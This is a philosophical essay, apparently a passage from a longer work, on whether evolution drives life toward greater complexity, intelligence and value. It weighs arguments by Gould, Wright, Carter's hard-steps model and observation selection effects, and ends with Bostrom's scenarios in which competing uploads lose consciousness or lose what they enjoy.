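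*Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026) concludes that life has followed the most probable path through a space of possible shapes as body sizes became more varied and levels of organisation accumulated, and takes this as a sign of necessity. But a path can be probable without anything driving life along it, just as a drunkard staggering at random beside a wall will very probably end up farther from it.

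### Lineages that became simpler

Parasites are the usual examples of lost complexity, but free-living animals have lost it too. The number of bones in the skull has fallen over the history of vertebrates, particularly in the lineage that led to mammals. The backbone became more complex in that same lineage, so neither skull nor spine reliably indicates the complexity of the whole animal. Ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid with coiled shells, evolved increasingly intricate seams between their shell chambers during the first half of their history, after which the average seam became slightly simpler. Corals have become less likely to live in colonies.

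Losses also occur at the level of cells and genes. Brewer's yeast is single-celled but descends from fungi that grew as many-celled threads. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, has about 600 genes, while its relative *E. coli* has more than 4,000. A general cause of rising complexity could still exist if gains outnumbered such losses, and biologists have proposed several such causes.

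### Arms races

Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford, reviewed Gould's *Full House* in *Human chauvinism* (1997). He thought Gould had made progress too easy to dismiss by tying it to complexity or to resemblance to humans. Dawkins defined it instead as a lineage's cumulative improvement in how well it fits its way of life, through a growing number of features that work together. Eyes evolve this way, with each improvement building on earlier ones. He expected such progress above all in arms races, where predators and prey each select for improvements in the other.

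Robert Wright, the journalist who had criticised Gould's earlier book, used arms races to argue for a trend toward complexity itself. His example, in an essay on Beliefnet, was the bombardier beetle, which mixes chemicals from two compartments and sprays attackers with the scalding result. Skunks and one species of mouse have evolved ways to make the beetle discharge its spray harmlessly before they eat it. Wright answered Gould's point that climates and seas change without lasting direction by arguing that an animal's surroundings consist largely of other organisms. If those organisms become more complex, even by chance, a species that adapts to them will tend to become more complex too, and so add to the complexity that others face.

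This is a gap in Gould's argument, but the feedback need not favour complexity. Prey can also escape by breeding faster, growing a thicker shell or becoming too small to be worth eating. An arms race may also stall once further improvements use more energy than they are worth.

Wright's evidence on intelligence comes from measurements by the neuroscientist Harry Jerison. Over tens of millions of years, North American carnivores and their prey both evolved larger brains for their size, while the brains of South American plant-eaters, which Wright says had no predators, hardly changed in relative size. But South America did have predators, including a sabre-toothed relative of the marsupials, so the comparison is weaker evidence than he suggests. In 2022 Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found that mammals' brains at first became smaller relative to their bodies after the dinosaurs died out,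 because body size increased faster than brain size. Relative brain size rose only later, perhaps as competition increased.

Arms races are therefore good evidence that some lineages are driven toward complexity, and toward intelligence where getting food depends on it. They are not evidence of a drive toward higher value. The beetle evolved a chemical weapon, and if gazelles and cheetahs both become faster, just as many gazelles may die as before.

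### Gains from cooperation

In *Nonzero* (2000), Wright added a more hopeful cause, the gains from non-zero-sum games, in which both players can benefit. When a well-fed vampire bat gives some blood to a starving one, it loses little and the other may survive. If they later change places, both are better off than if neither had shared. Wright thought that such gains led genes to combine into cells, cells into bodies and people into ever larger societies, each more complex than its members.

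Cooperation can also select for intelligence, because an animal that returns favours has to remember who has helped it. Vampire bats have larger forebrains than other bats. Male dolphins form alliances, and alliances of alliances, against rival males. Since tool use, communication and cooperation all occur in several kinds of animal, Wright argued that some species was likely to combine them eventually. He compared evolution to a lottery, in which any given player is very unlikely to win but somebody is likely to. However, many lotteries have no winner in a given week, and estimating the chance of a winner requires knowing how many tickets there were and how many would have won.

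Wright's argument comes closer than any other here to supporting a drive toward value. Care for relatives and the exchange of favours have evolved many times, and in humans they involve love and sympathy. He suggested that these feelings were probable all along. But cooperation can benefit both partners at someone else's expense. Alliances among male dolphins, for example, help them herd females, who often try to escape. One partner may also take nearly all of the gain. Wright acknowledged much of this, writing that "among the things we do for loved ones is hate their enemies". Selection for cooperation can produce kindness within a group without generally favouring kindness to outsiders.

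### Major transitions

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described some of the same steps in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), without claiming that anything made them inevitable. Their list begins with self-copying molecules and ends with human language. In between, separate genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into cells with nuclei, single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. In many of these transitions, things that had reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Several also brought new ways to store or pass on information.

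Such steps can be hard to reverse. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria but have lost most of their genes, so they could not live alone again. If lineages can easily enter a transition and seldom leave it, complexity will accumulate even when nothing favours it in general. Yet reversals do happen. Yeast is one example, and another is some sweat bees, which live alone although their ancestors lived in colonies.

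Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they generally do. McShea found no single standard of complexity by which every step on their list of major transitions was an increase, and suspected that the steps were united by their closeness to humans. *Phylogenetic Tests of Directional Bias in Hierarchical Evolution* points out that there are too few major transitions for statistical analysis, and proposes studying smaller steps instead, such as the difference between *Gonium*, an alga whose cells are all alike, and *Volvox*, which has two kinds.

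Apart from language, few of these transitions have much to do with intelligence. Plants and fungi went through several of them and never evolved brains. A larger whole also doesn't have to be good for its members. A worker ant usually raises her mother's offspring instead of her own, and a body stays healthy partly because its damaged cells destroy themselves. People who became parts of a larger organism might mind such treatment, though cells presumably do not.

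### Parts that drift apart

McShea had found no drive toward complexity in mammal backbones, but in *Biology's First Law* (2010) he and Robert Brandon proposed a universal tendency for parts to become different from one another unless selection or something else prevents it. They called this the zero-force evolutionary law and compared it to the aging of a picket fence. The pickets are alike when new, but over the years one loses some paint, another cracks and a third grows moss, so they come to differ without anyone intending it.

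The same thing can happen to the repeated parts of a body, such as vertebrae or duplicated genes. Suppose that two parts start out identical and each becomes one unit larger or smaller at random in every generation. The square of the difference between them grows by 2 per generation on average, so after *n* generations they typically differ by about √(2*n*) units, which is 14 units after 100 generations and 141 after 10,000. The size of the difference cannot fall below zero, so this is again a random walk beside a wall, but between parts of one body rather than between lineages.

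In 2013 Leonore Fleming and McShea reported that laboratory mutants of fruit flies tended to be more complex than normal flies, as the law predicts. Flies in the wild have not accumulated these changes, presumably because selection removes most of them. Because selection can cancel the predicted tendency, fossils can hardly refute the law. Jones and colleagues found no steady rise in the complexity of backbones, which they had taken as one possible consequence of the law, but a defender can reply that selection or some other constraint prevented it.

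If the law is true, it is a general cause of complexity and gives selection more varied parts to work on. But it concerns only how far the parts differ, not whether they work together. In this sense, an old fence is more complex than a new one, and a car is more complex after a crash. A brain needs a very particular arrangement of parts, which undirected change is much more likely to spoil than to create.

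### The law of increasing functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and seven colleagues argued that minerals, stars and living things all evolve in the same sense. Each consists of many components that can combine in many ways, and some combinations last or work better than others. They proposed a law that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions.

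Functional information measures how rare it is for a configuration to perform a function at least as well as a given one. If *F* is the fraction of all possible configurations that do, the functional information is −log₂ *F*. A strand of RNA ten units long has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If 1,024 of them bind to a target at least moderately well, *F* is 1/1,024, and moderate binding has 10 bits of functional information. If only one sequence binds very well, its functional information is 20 bits. Selection for binding therefore raises functional information as it finds better sequences.

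The law comes close to being true by definition, since selecting for a function means keeping what performs it better. It also predicts an increase only where selection for a function takes place, and does not predict which function that will be. When fish in a dark cave lose their eyes, functional information for seeing falls while functional information for saving energy may rise, and the law provides no way to add the two together. Functional information is also hard to measure in whole organisms, because researchers can test large numbers of short RNA strands but cannot survey all the possible ways to build a fish.

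In 2024 Hazen and Wong used minerals to examine whether growth in functional information is open-ended or has a limit. A limit is plausible for minerals, because the elements on a planet can form only so many stable crystals. The growth could therefore be universal and still stop at some point.

The law supports a drive toward complexity only where complex things perform a function better than simple ones, and a drive toward intelligence only where selection favours intelligence. It applies equally to all functions, whether or not they benefit anyone else. For example, a virus that evolves to spread more easily between people gains functional information for spreading, but this does not benefit the people it infects.

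## Why our own existence is weak evidence for a drive toward intelligence

A progressivist who cannot find a general drive in the fossils can still point to the outcome. Life began as single cells and eventually produced beings who study its history, which can look like more than luck. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, grants that complexity, knowledge and consciousness have increased, and is willing to call the increase progress. He rejects what he calls the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, past success is a good reason to expect evolution to keep leading somewhere desirable. His first objection is that the success may have been luck. (His second is that even a reliable rise in complexity could stop being good.)

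Bostrom asks readers to suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life arises, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. Observers on the remaining 0.1% would still find a long record of success behind them, running from simple cells to themselves. The record would look the same if nearly every planet with life produced observers, so we cannot tell from it which situation we are in. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only places with observers can be observed from within.

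### Whether existing is evidence

For example, one hypothesis might be that 99.9% of planets with life produce observers, and another that only 0.1% do. By Bayes's rule, evidence favours the hypothesis that makes it more probable, by the ratio of the two probabilities.

If the universe contained a single living planet, the existence of observers would favour the first hypothesis by 999 to 1. With more planets, this advantage shrinks. If each of *N* planets has a chance *p* of producing observers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 1,000 planets, this is about 63% on the second hypothesis and practically certain on the first, so the odds are only about 1.6 to 1. With 10,000 planets, it is above 99.99% on both. So in a large universe, the existence of observers somewhere favours neither hypothesis.

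The self-indication assumption gives a different answer. It holds that each person should treat their own existence as evidence and favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. If every successful planet has the same number of observers, the first hypothesis implies 999 times as many as the second, so each person should favour it by 999 to 1, however large the universe is.

The self-indication assumption appeals to many people because it cancels the Doomsday argument. Suppose that either 100 billion or 100 trillion humans will ever live, and that you are roughly the 50 billionth. If you reason as though you were a random human, your birth rank is 1,000 times as likely under the smaller total, so humanity will probably end fairly soon. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from birth order. The assumption favours the larger total by the same factor, which restores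 the original odds. However, *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examines several arguments for the assumption and finds them flawed or inconclusive.

The best-known difficulty for the self-indication assumption is the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and are about to run an experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true.

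*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a rule that avoids this. Suppose Alice is one of *M* observers in a universe. The chance that somebody has exactly her memories is *εM*, where *ε* is tiny. The chance that she, out of all *M*, is the one whose evidence is under analysis is 1/*M*. Multiplying the two gives *ε* for any *M* above zero, so Alice can rule out only hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers at all. If she left out the second factor, and started with no idea of even the order of magnitude of the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises, she would become 99.9% sure that it is more than one in a thousand, without knowing any astronomy.

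The second factor also brings back the Doomsday argument, which Brewer and colleagues accept in a mild form. Each rule has a consequence that many people find hard to believe, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

If the self-indication assumption is wrong, Bostrom's objection stands. If it is right, our existence is strong evidence that there are many observers, but this supports progressivism less than it seems to. Suppose only 0.1% of living planets produce observers, but there are 999 times as many living planets. The number of observers is then the same as on the optimistic hypothesis, so the assumption favours neither. It favours large populations, whether they come from a drive toward intelligence or from many lucky planets. The calculation does not use the long record of progress on Earth.

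The self-indication assumption may also weaken the projection claim. Robin Hanson has argued that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy must be very improbable, because we see no such civilisations. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. In 2010 Katja Grace pointed out that the self-indication assumption favours hypotheses with many civilisations at our stage. If there are many and none of them spreads, most must fail later, and ours probably will too.

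### Carter's hard steps

Bostrom thought that only a much more careful study of evolutionary history could overcome the selection effect, and he left that to others. Such a study can use details that our existence did not depend on. We would still be here if crows had never evolved tool use, so the fact that they did is fair evidence that this kind of intelligence is not extremely improbable. But crows and humans both inherited complex cells and nervous systems from a common ancestor, so we cannot learn from crows how probable those earlier steps were.

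In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. He saw no reason why evolution and the burning of stars, which are different processes, should take similar lengths of time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we would probably find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about as long, that would be a strange coincidence. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts. If he is right, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do often produce them late in their star's life.

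He attributed the delay to hard steps, which are transitions so improbable that the expected wait for each is longer than the planet stays habitable. Suppose that *n* of them must happen in order within a habitable window *T*, and that each has a small, constant chance of happening each year.

1. The chance that all *n* steps are complete by time *t* is nearly proportional to *t*^*n*.
2. Among the rare planets that complete them all within the window, the share that have finished by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)^*n*.
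3. The average finishing time on those planets is *nT*/(*n* + 1), which leaves *T*/(*n* + 1) of the window.

The steps also tend to be evenly spaced, with the *m*th arriving on average at *mT*/(*n* + 1). These formulas don't depend on how difficult each step is. On planets where both steps succeed, a step with an expected wait of 50 billion years takes the same time, on average, as one with an expected wait of 50 trillion.

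*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) puts the window for Earth at about 5.7 billion years, because the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable long before the Sun dies. Humans arrived about 80% of the way through. Setting *n*/(*n* + 1) equal to 0.8 gives *n* = 4, and the time left is 5.7/5, or about 1.1 billion years. Carter originally assumed a window of 10 billion years, which suggested only one or two steps. He raised his estimate of the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

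A single arrival time is weak evidence about the number of steps. In this model, an arrival at 80% is equally probable with four steps or five, and about half as probable with one step or twelve. The spacing of other events adds a little evidence. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) lists the five most popular candidates as the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three, roughly as the model predicts.

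If intelligence required several hard steps, evolution has no tendency to produce it in the time that planets usually stay habitable. Selection might still favour larger brains in some lineages after those steps, as it seems to have done in primates.

### How improbable the steps might be

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed the number of transitions at four (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence) and asked what their dates imply about their difficulty. They assumed little about the expected wait for each, giving equal probability to every tenfold range from a few minutes to 10 billion billion years. They corrected for the selection effect by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all four transitions would finish in time.

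The dates rule out very short typical waits, since a transition that normally takes a million years would hardly have taken a billion. Typical waits could still be very long, because observers exist only where the transitions happened anyway. With three transitions, more than 99% of the final probability was on rates that give an Earth-like planet less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence, and more than 90% was on rates that give it less than one chance in a trillion.

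Much of this pessimism came from the starting assumptions of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, which gave 73% probability to a chance of intelligence below 1% before they used any dates. The dates fit a long expected wait about as well as an enormously long one, so the result depends on the longest expected wait one is willing to consider. If they capped expected waits at about 40 billion years, the final probability that intelligence had a better than one in ten chance would be 10%. They think such a limit is unreasonably strict, because some transitions may have needed a rare combination of many chance events. They acknowledge that the self-indication assumption would reverse their conclusion, but they resist that assumption because it supports any theory, however bizarre, that implies enough observers.

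*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) uses a method meant to satisfy people who start with very different opinions, and finds odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare. It finds stronger odds, at least 2.8 to 1, that life usually starts quickly. But even an early start is ambiguous evidence, because if intelligence takes a long time to evolve, only planets where life began early will have observers.

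The hard-step model also makes it puzzling that we orbit the Sun rather than a red dwarf. Red dwarfs are far more common and typically last about a trillion years. If one of their planets stayed habitable 100 times as long as Earth, it would be 100⁴, or 100 million, times as likely to complete four hard steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that planets of red dwarfs must be bad places for complex life, which astronomers may be able to check. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, suggest instead that expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe and prevent newcomers from evolving, so observers like us would have to appear early or not at all. Either explanation may be right, but the model doesn't fit the facts without one of them.

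### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues deny that the model needs any hard steps. They argue that humans appeared late because the conditions we need developed late, whereas Carter had assumed that nothing in particular delayed us. Permanent human settlements need at least 53–59% of the present level of oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only since about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history. Animals and complex cells need much less oxygen, but they too probably had to wait until it began to accumulate, more than two billion years ago.

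They also question whether the candidate steps happened only once. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthesis about 100 million years ago in much the same way that other complex cells had more than a billion years ago, by absorbing bacteria. Biologists had long treated the earlier event as unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if so small a group had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about it. A successful innovation can also prevent its own repetition. New life could hardly begin today, for instance, because existing organisms would eat it and oxygen would destroy its ingredients.

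If Mills and colleagues are right, the broad course of evolution may be fairly predictable, which is closer to what progressivists believe. But they do not claim to have refuted the hard-step model, and they note that suitable conditions allow an innovation without causing it. Oxygen levels do not explain why only one species has built a civilisation in the 400 million years since they became high enough. It is also unclear whether oxygen normally rises while a planet is still habitable. If it usually does not, the rise of oxygen is itself a hard step, which Mills and colleagues accept may be the case.

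Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve before land vertebrates did. These assumptions made fast transitions more probable, but over 60% of the probability was still on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion. That figure again depends on their counting enormous waits as possible.

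Watson combined the two explanations by adding delays after some hard steps, when the next step could not yet happen because the planet was still changing. If these delays total Δ, the last step arrives on average at (*nT* + Δ)/(*n* + 1). He put Δ at about 1.5 billion years for Earth, which reduces the best estimate of the number of hard steps from four to between two and three. He counted human intelligence as one of them, since he saw no reason why a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years. He suggested oxygen-producing photosynthesis and, less confidently, complex cells as the others.

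Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the genetic code and symbolic language were hard to evolve because a code is useless without something that can read it. The instructions for building the molecules that read the genetic code are written in that code, so the code and its readers had to develop together. They think language posed a similar problem, since words are useful only to those who can already interpret them. They use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a transition. This would explain the difficulty, but it is a conjecture, and they do not estimate how often evolution takes such a path. A crude code that was often misread might still have been better than none, and selection could then have gradually improved both the code and its readers.

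Astronomers may be able to settle part of the dispute with telescopes. If photosynthesis was a hard step, they should find almost no planets with both oxygen and methane in their atmospheres, a combination that is difficult to explain without life. If there were no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. But even if they are common, that would not show that evolution is likely to produce intelligence, because those planets might all have only algae.

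## Bostrom's argument that complexity can rise while value disappears

In his second objection to the Panglossian view, Bostrom is willing to suppose that the rise of intelligent life was "robust and nearly inevitable" rather than lucky. He also counts the longer lives and greater knowledge of recent centuries as part of the same progress. He denies only the projection claim, arguing that complexity and intelligence could keep rising while everything that makes them worth having dies out.

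To isolate this possibility, he sets aside both sudden catastrophes, such as nuclear war, and futures in which life becomes simpler again, as barnacles did. He circulated a draft in May 2001 and published the paper in 2004. The version on his website cites works from as late as 2009.

### What the argument takes from Gould and Wright

Bostrom takes almost nothing from Gould in this argument. He cites Gould once, in the paper's first note, which lists Robert Wright's *Nonzero* as the case for a trend toward complexity and Gould's *Wonderful Life* as the case against. (Bostrom places Wright's criticism of Gould in chapter 9, but Wright (1999) adapted his *New Yorker* essay against Gould from chapters 19 and 20.) The paper does not mention *Full House*, with its left wall and random walk. Gould's view that a replay of evolution would not produce human intelligence supports the objection that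 past progress may have been luck. When Bostrom argues that progress could stop being good, he assumes for the sake of argument that Gould was wrong.

Bostrom relies more on Wright. In note 26 he says Wright makes a "persuasive" case that human coordination and political integration have grown over the long run. In *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review of *Nonzero*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama says Wright expects cultural evolution to lead eventually to global cooperation. Bostrom cites the growth in coordination and integration to support his proposed remedy, a "singleton", or single highest decision-making power for the world, which could use laws, taxes and subsidies to keep valuable kinds of being from dying out.

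In Engelsberg Ideas' *Does evolution have a moral or spiritual dimension?*, an essay from 2002, Wright again described moral feelings such as love as likely products of evolution, but he denied that genetic evolution "features moral progress". He thought that cultural evolution had widened people's sympathies, largely because distant peoples had come to depend on one another economically. If so, people may stop treating strangers decently once those strangers have nothing left to trade. That could happen in both of Bostrom's scenarios, where the beings with lives worth living fall behind economically.

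### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads, minds that run on computers. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices and use the scans to map every neuron and connection, and a powerful computer would then emulate the whole. Bostrom continues the story roughly as follows:

1. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves.
2. Researchers learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect them to parts of other minds.
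3. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more and spread.
4. Uploads begin to hire modules for things they used to do themselves. They start with their accounts, go on to putting their thoughts into words, and end with decisions about their own lives, which a hired "executive-module" makes after scanning their goals.
5. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans. They may enjoy it, but it is inefficient, and more efficient rivals gradually replace them.
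6. Eventually there may be only networks of modules, far more capable than any human being, with nobody conscious among them.

He compares such networks to companies. A company is very complex, but most people assume that it feels nothing beyond what its staff feel, and its owners can close it down without wronging it. If single modules were too simple to be conscious, and the networks were no more conscious than a company, the society would be rich, brilliant and, in his word, "uninhabited". The loss would be that nobody was there to enjoy the wealth, not that machines had replaced biological humans, since he thinks it makes no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

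The fifth step assumes that buying mental work costs less than doing it oneself. Bostrom refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms employ people instead of buying each task on the market. Coase answered that using the market has its own costs, such as finding suppliers and agreeing on terms. Buying mental work could have similar costs. If a language module has to fit a particular mathematics module, and both have to fit the module that makes decisions, the most efficient unit may be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains that cannot copy their parts or exchange signals with each other at high speed.

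The gap between the fifth step and the sixth is larger. Someone who hires an accountant does not become less conscious, and an upload that outsourced everything except enjoying the results would be idle but still conscious. Competition would remove it only if its consciousness used more resources than it helped to gain, and whether consciousness is useful in that way is disputed.

Bostrom kept the scenario in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 18*, a guide for an online reading group, the book also suggests that minds that outsource much of their thinking would gradually become less distinct from one another.

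### All work and no fun

In the second scenario everyone stays conscious, but life loses most of what people enjoy for its own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and bringing up children. People enjoy these things because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom asks what reason there is to think it will keep helping. In future, selection might favour workers who do only dull, repetitive tasks aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

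Robin Hanson, who has worked out the economics of uploads in detail, is less gloomy. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 18*, he pointed out that uploads could be poor, in that they had to work long hours to survive, yet live in surroundings that would look luxurious to us and never feel pain, hunger or cold. Another reader replied that uploads could have such comforts only if these did not distract them from work. Hanson agreed, but thought luxury could meet that condition.

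The guide also quotes Hanson's comparison of people who reject such descendants to parents who disown a child. He writes that foragers often criticised neighbouring farmers, and that farmers criticised industrial society. He advises people to find out what their descendants would enjoy and take pride in before deciding to fight their existence. The advice is sensible for the hard-working uploads, who might find more in their work than the word "drudgery" suggests, but it does not apply to the mindless outsourcers, who would have no point of view to consider.

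### Why present comfort may be temporary

These futures can seem far-fetched to people who have leisure, good food and small families. Bostrom replies that human beings are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their inherited desires do not maximise their number of descendants in the modern world. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Few men do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and an affection for children, but no great desire for descendants as such. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children.

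If technology and society stayed as they are, people who wanted more children or disliked contraception would slowly become more common. Ideas that favour large families could spread faster. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a North American Protestant sect that opposes birth control. Hutterite women averaged about nine children in the mid-twentieth century. If everyone had families that size and every child survived to do the same, the population would multiply by 4.5 each generation, or grow by about 5% a year if generations lasted 30 years. Bostrom (2009) put the growth of the world economy at about 3% a year and that of population at just over 1%, so average income was rising by nearly 2% a year. If population grew at the Hutterite rate and economic growth stayed the same, average income would fall by about 2% a year and halve in about 34 years.

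The economist Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that higher wages would lead workers to raise more children, who would then drive wages down again. Bostrom thinks the past two centuries, which seem to refute this, show only what happens when people reproduce slowly and do not much want to reproduce faster. An upload could produce a fully grown copy of itself almost at once. If it and its copies doubled their number every day, there would be more than a billion after 30 days. Even if a civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, its resources could not keep up, because they would grow only as a power of time, while unrestricted copying is exponential. Unless something limited the copying, incomes would fall until most uploads could barely pay for their own computing.

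This argument weakens part of the evidence for the Panglossian view. Living standards rose over the past two centuries partly because people had fewer children than selection would favour, so the improvement is poor evidence that people will be comfortable once selection has had time to change them. The argument does not weaken the older evidence, because love and play evolved while selection was acting at full strength. Human genes would take many generations to change, so any rapid return to subsistence depends on uploads or other minds that are easy to copy.

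### Whether display could preserve art and play

Disequilibrium does not explain why people dance, joke and write poetry, because their Ice Age ancestors already did many equally impractical things. Many biologists explain such behaviour as display that is hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry a huge tail, so a peahen can rely on the tail as a sign of health. If future beings also had to prove their qualities to each other, the benefits of music and wit might outweigh the effort they take.

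Bostrom gives three reasons for doubting this. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads that copy themselves do not need mates. There may also be ways to prove one's qualities that use fewer resources. Banks already rely more on borrowers' statements and certificates of ownership than on their expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might certify its abilities with far fewer resources than a display requires. Finally, future displays might or might not be valuable in themselves, since some existing ones are worthless. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, on the north-west coast of America, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own property, and some men prove their toughness in gang fights.

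The point about mates is the weakest of the three, since people also display to impress rivals, as in the potlatch. Auditing is a more serious threat to art and play. But an auditor can certify only qualities that someone already knows how to measure, and an original joke may reveal a quality that nobody had thought to test. Some kinds of play might therefore survive as display, but this is too uncertain to support a forecast.

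### Two senses of being outcompeted

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that remain conscious and still do things they enjoy for their own sake. In his two scenarios, less playful rivals outcompete them. A toy case, which is not in his paper, shows how small an advantage the rivals would need. Suppose a population consists of hobbyists, who spend some of their resources on enjoyment, and copiers, who spend everything on making more copiers and so multiply 1% faster per generation. The copiers start as 1% of the population.

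The ratio of copiers to hobbyists rises by 1% each generation. For copiers to go from 1% of the population to 99%, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. This takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.01, or about 924 generations. That is about 23,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years, as in humans, or about two and a half years if uploads make copies daily.

The hobbyists' fate depends on whether the population can keep growing. If hobbyists increase by 1% per generation and copiers by about 2%, then after 924 generations there are nearly 10,000 times as many hobbyists as at the start, although their share of the population has fallen from 99% to 1%. If the population is limited to a million, the number of hobbyists falls from 990,000 to about 10,000 in the same time, and after another 924 generations only about one is left.

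Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. Their share of the world's wealth might shrink while they kept what they owned, or they might lose what they owned and die out. If everyone respected property rights, they could live on their existing wealth. Bostrom doubts that they could keep it for ever, because much more powerful rivals might take it or influence governments to pass laws that favoured those rivals. People who wanted eudaemonic agents to survive could pay to support them, but if there were a million such people, each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each might leave the expense to the others.

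He considers even the loss of share a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have used for something better. He was less definite in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he set out the argument in eleven steps and said that whether a relative decline is bad enough to count as a disaster depends on how much potential is lost. The earlier version is easier to defend. A world with 10,000 times as many people living happily would be a disaster only by comparison with an even better one, and a progressivist could fairly call it progress. If the hobbyists went extinct, however, that would contradict the projection claim outright.

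The toy case assumes that copiers always have the same advantage and never help hobbyists, but Bostrom notes that they might help. Robots without feelings could produce so much that eudaemonic agents ended up wealthier, though with a smaller share of the total. Even a war might not destroy the less efficient side. Advanced beings might be able to commit permanently and verifiably to an alliance, and eudaemonic agents who had joined the winning alliance would then be safe.

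But hobbyists could also disappear even if they were as efficient as copiers. If one in a thousand turned into a copier each generation and no copier ever changed back, half the hobbyists would be gone after about 700 generations. Bostrom thinks uploads could prevent almost all copying errors by checking each copy against the original. He is less confident that they could foresee how learning, new abilities or modules from other minds would change what they want.

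### Fitter but not worthier

Bostrom denies that the copiers would deserve to win just because they would win. In his example, a plague kills all mammals. The germs would have proved fitter than their victims, but their victory would not be a good thing. He thinks few people would openly say that the winners deserve to win, but he considers it quite possible that some feel a related deference to the natural order or accept that might makes right.

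The example works the same way as T. H. Huxley's lichens but is more persuasive, because nearly everyone would object to the death of all mammals, while not everyone cares which plants grow in a cold Europe.

Moravec wanted people to make way for machines partly because the machines would be more intelligent. Germs have no intelligence, so the example of the plague does not fully refute him. The mindless outsourcers are a better test of his view because they are much more intelligent than humans but have no experiences. Anyone who still thinks they should inherit the world must believe that intelligence is valuable even without consciousness, and the outsourcers' success in the competition is no evidence for that.

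### How much two possible futures can prove

Bostrom finds no strong reason to believe or to deny that evolution will lead to one of these scenarios by default. He had gone further in the earlier *Existential Risks*, where he listed the erosion of human values by evolution among the dangers that appear to have "significant probability".

His caution influenced other transhumanists. Max More's 1998 principles for the Extropians began with "Perpetual Progress", according to Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*. In 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the board of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ adopted a new declaration with the warning that "not all change is progress". Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, denied that history shows progress even so far, partly because modern technology has greatly increased the number of ways humanity could destroy itself. Bostrom's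 argument does not depend on this claim, so it can also persuade people who think life has improved.

Bostrom's two scenarios are enough to refute a guarantee that evolution leads to higher value, because competition and growing complexity, the causes that progressivists rely on, produce the bad outcome in both. But the Panglossian view, as he defines it, is only that past success gives good grounds for optimism, and a merely possible exception does not refute that. If a scenario requires four independent conditions, each with an even chance of being met, its probability is one in sixteen, or about 6%. That is enough to rule out a guarantee, but an optimist could still be right to expect a good outcome.

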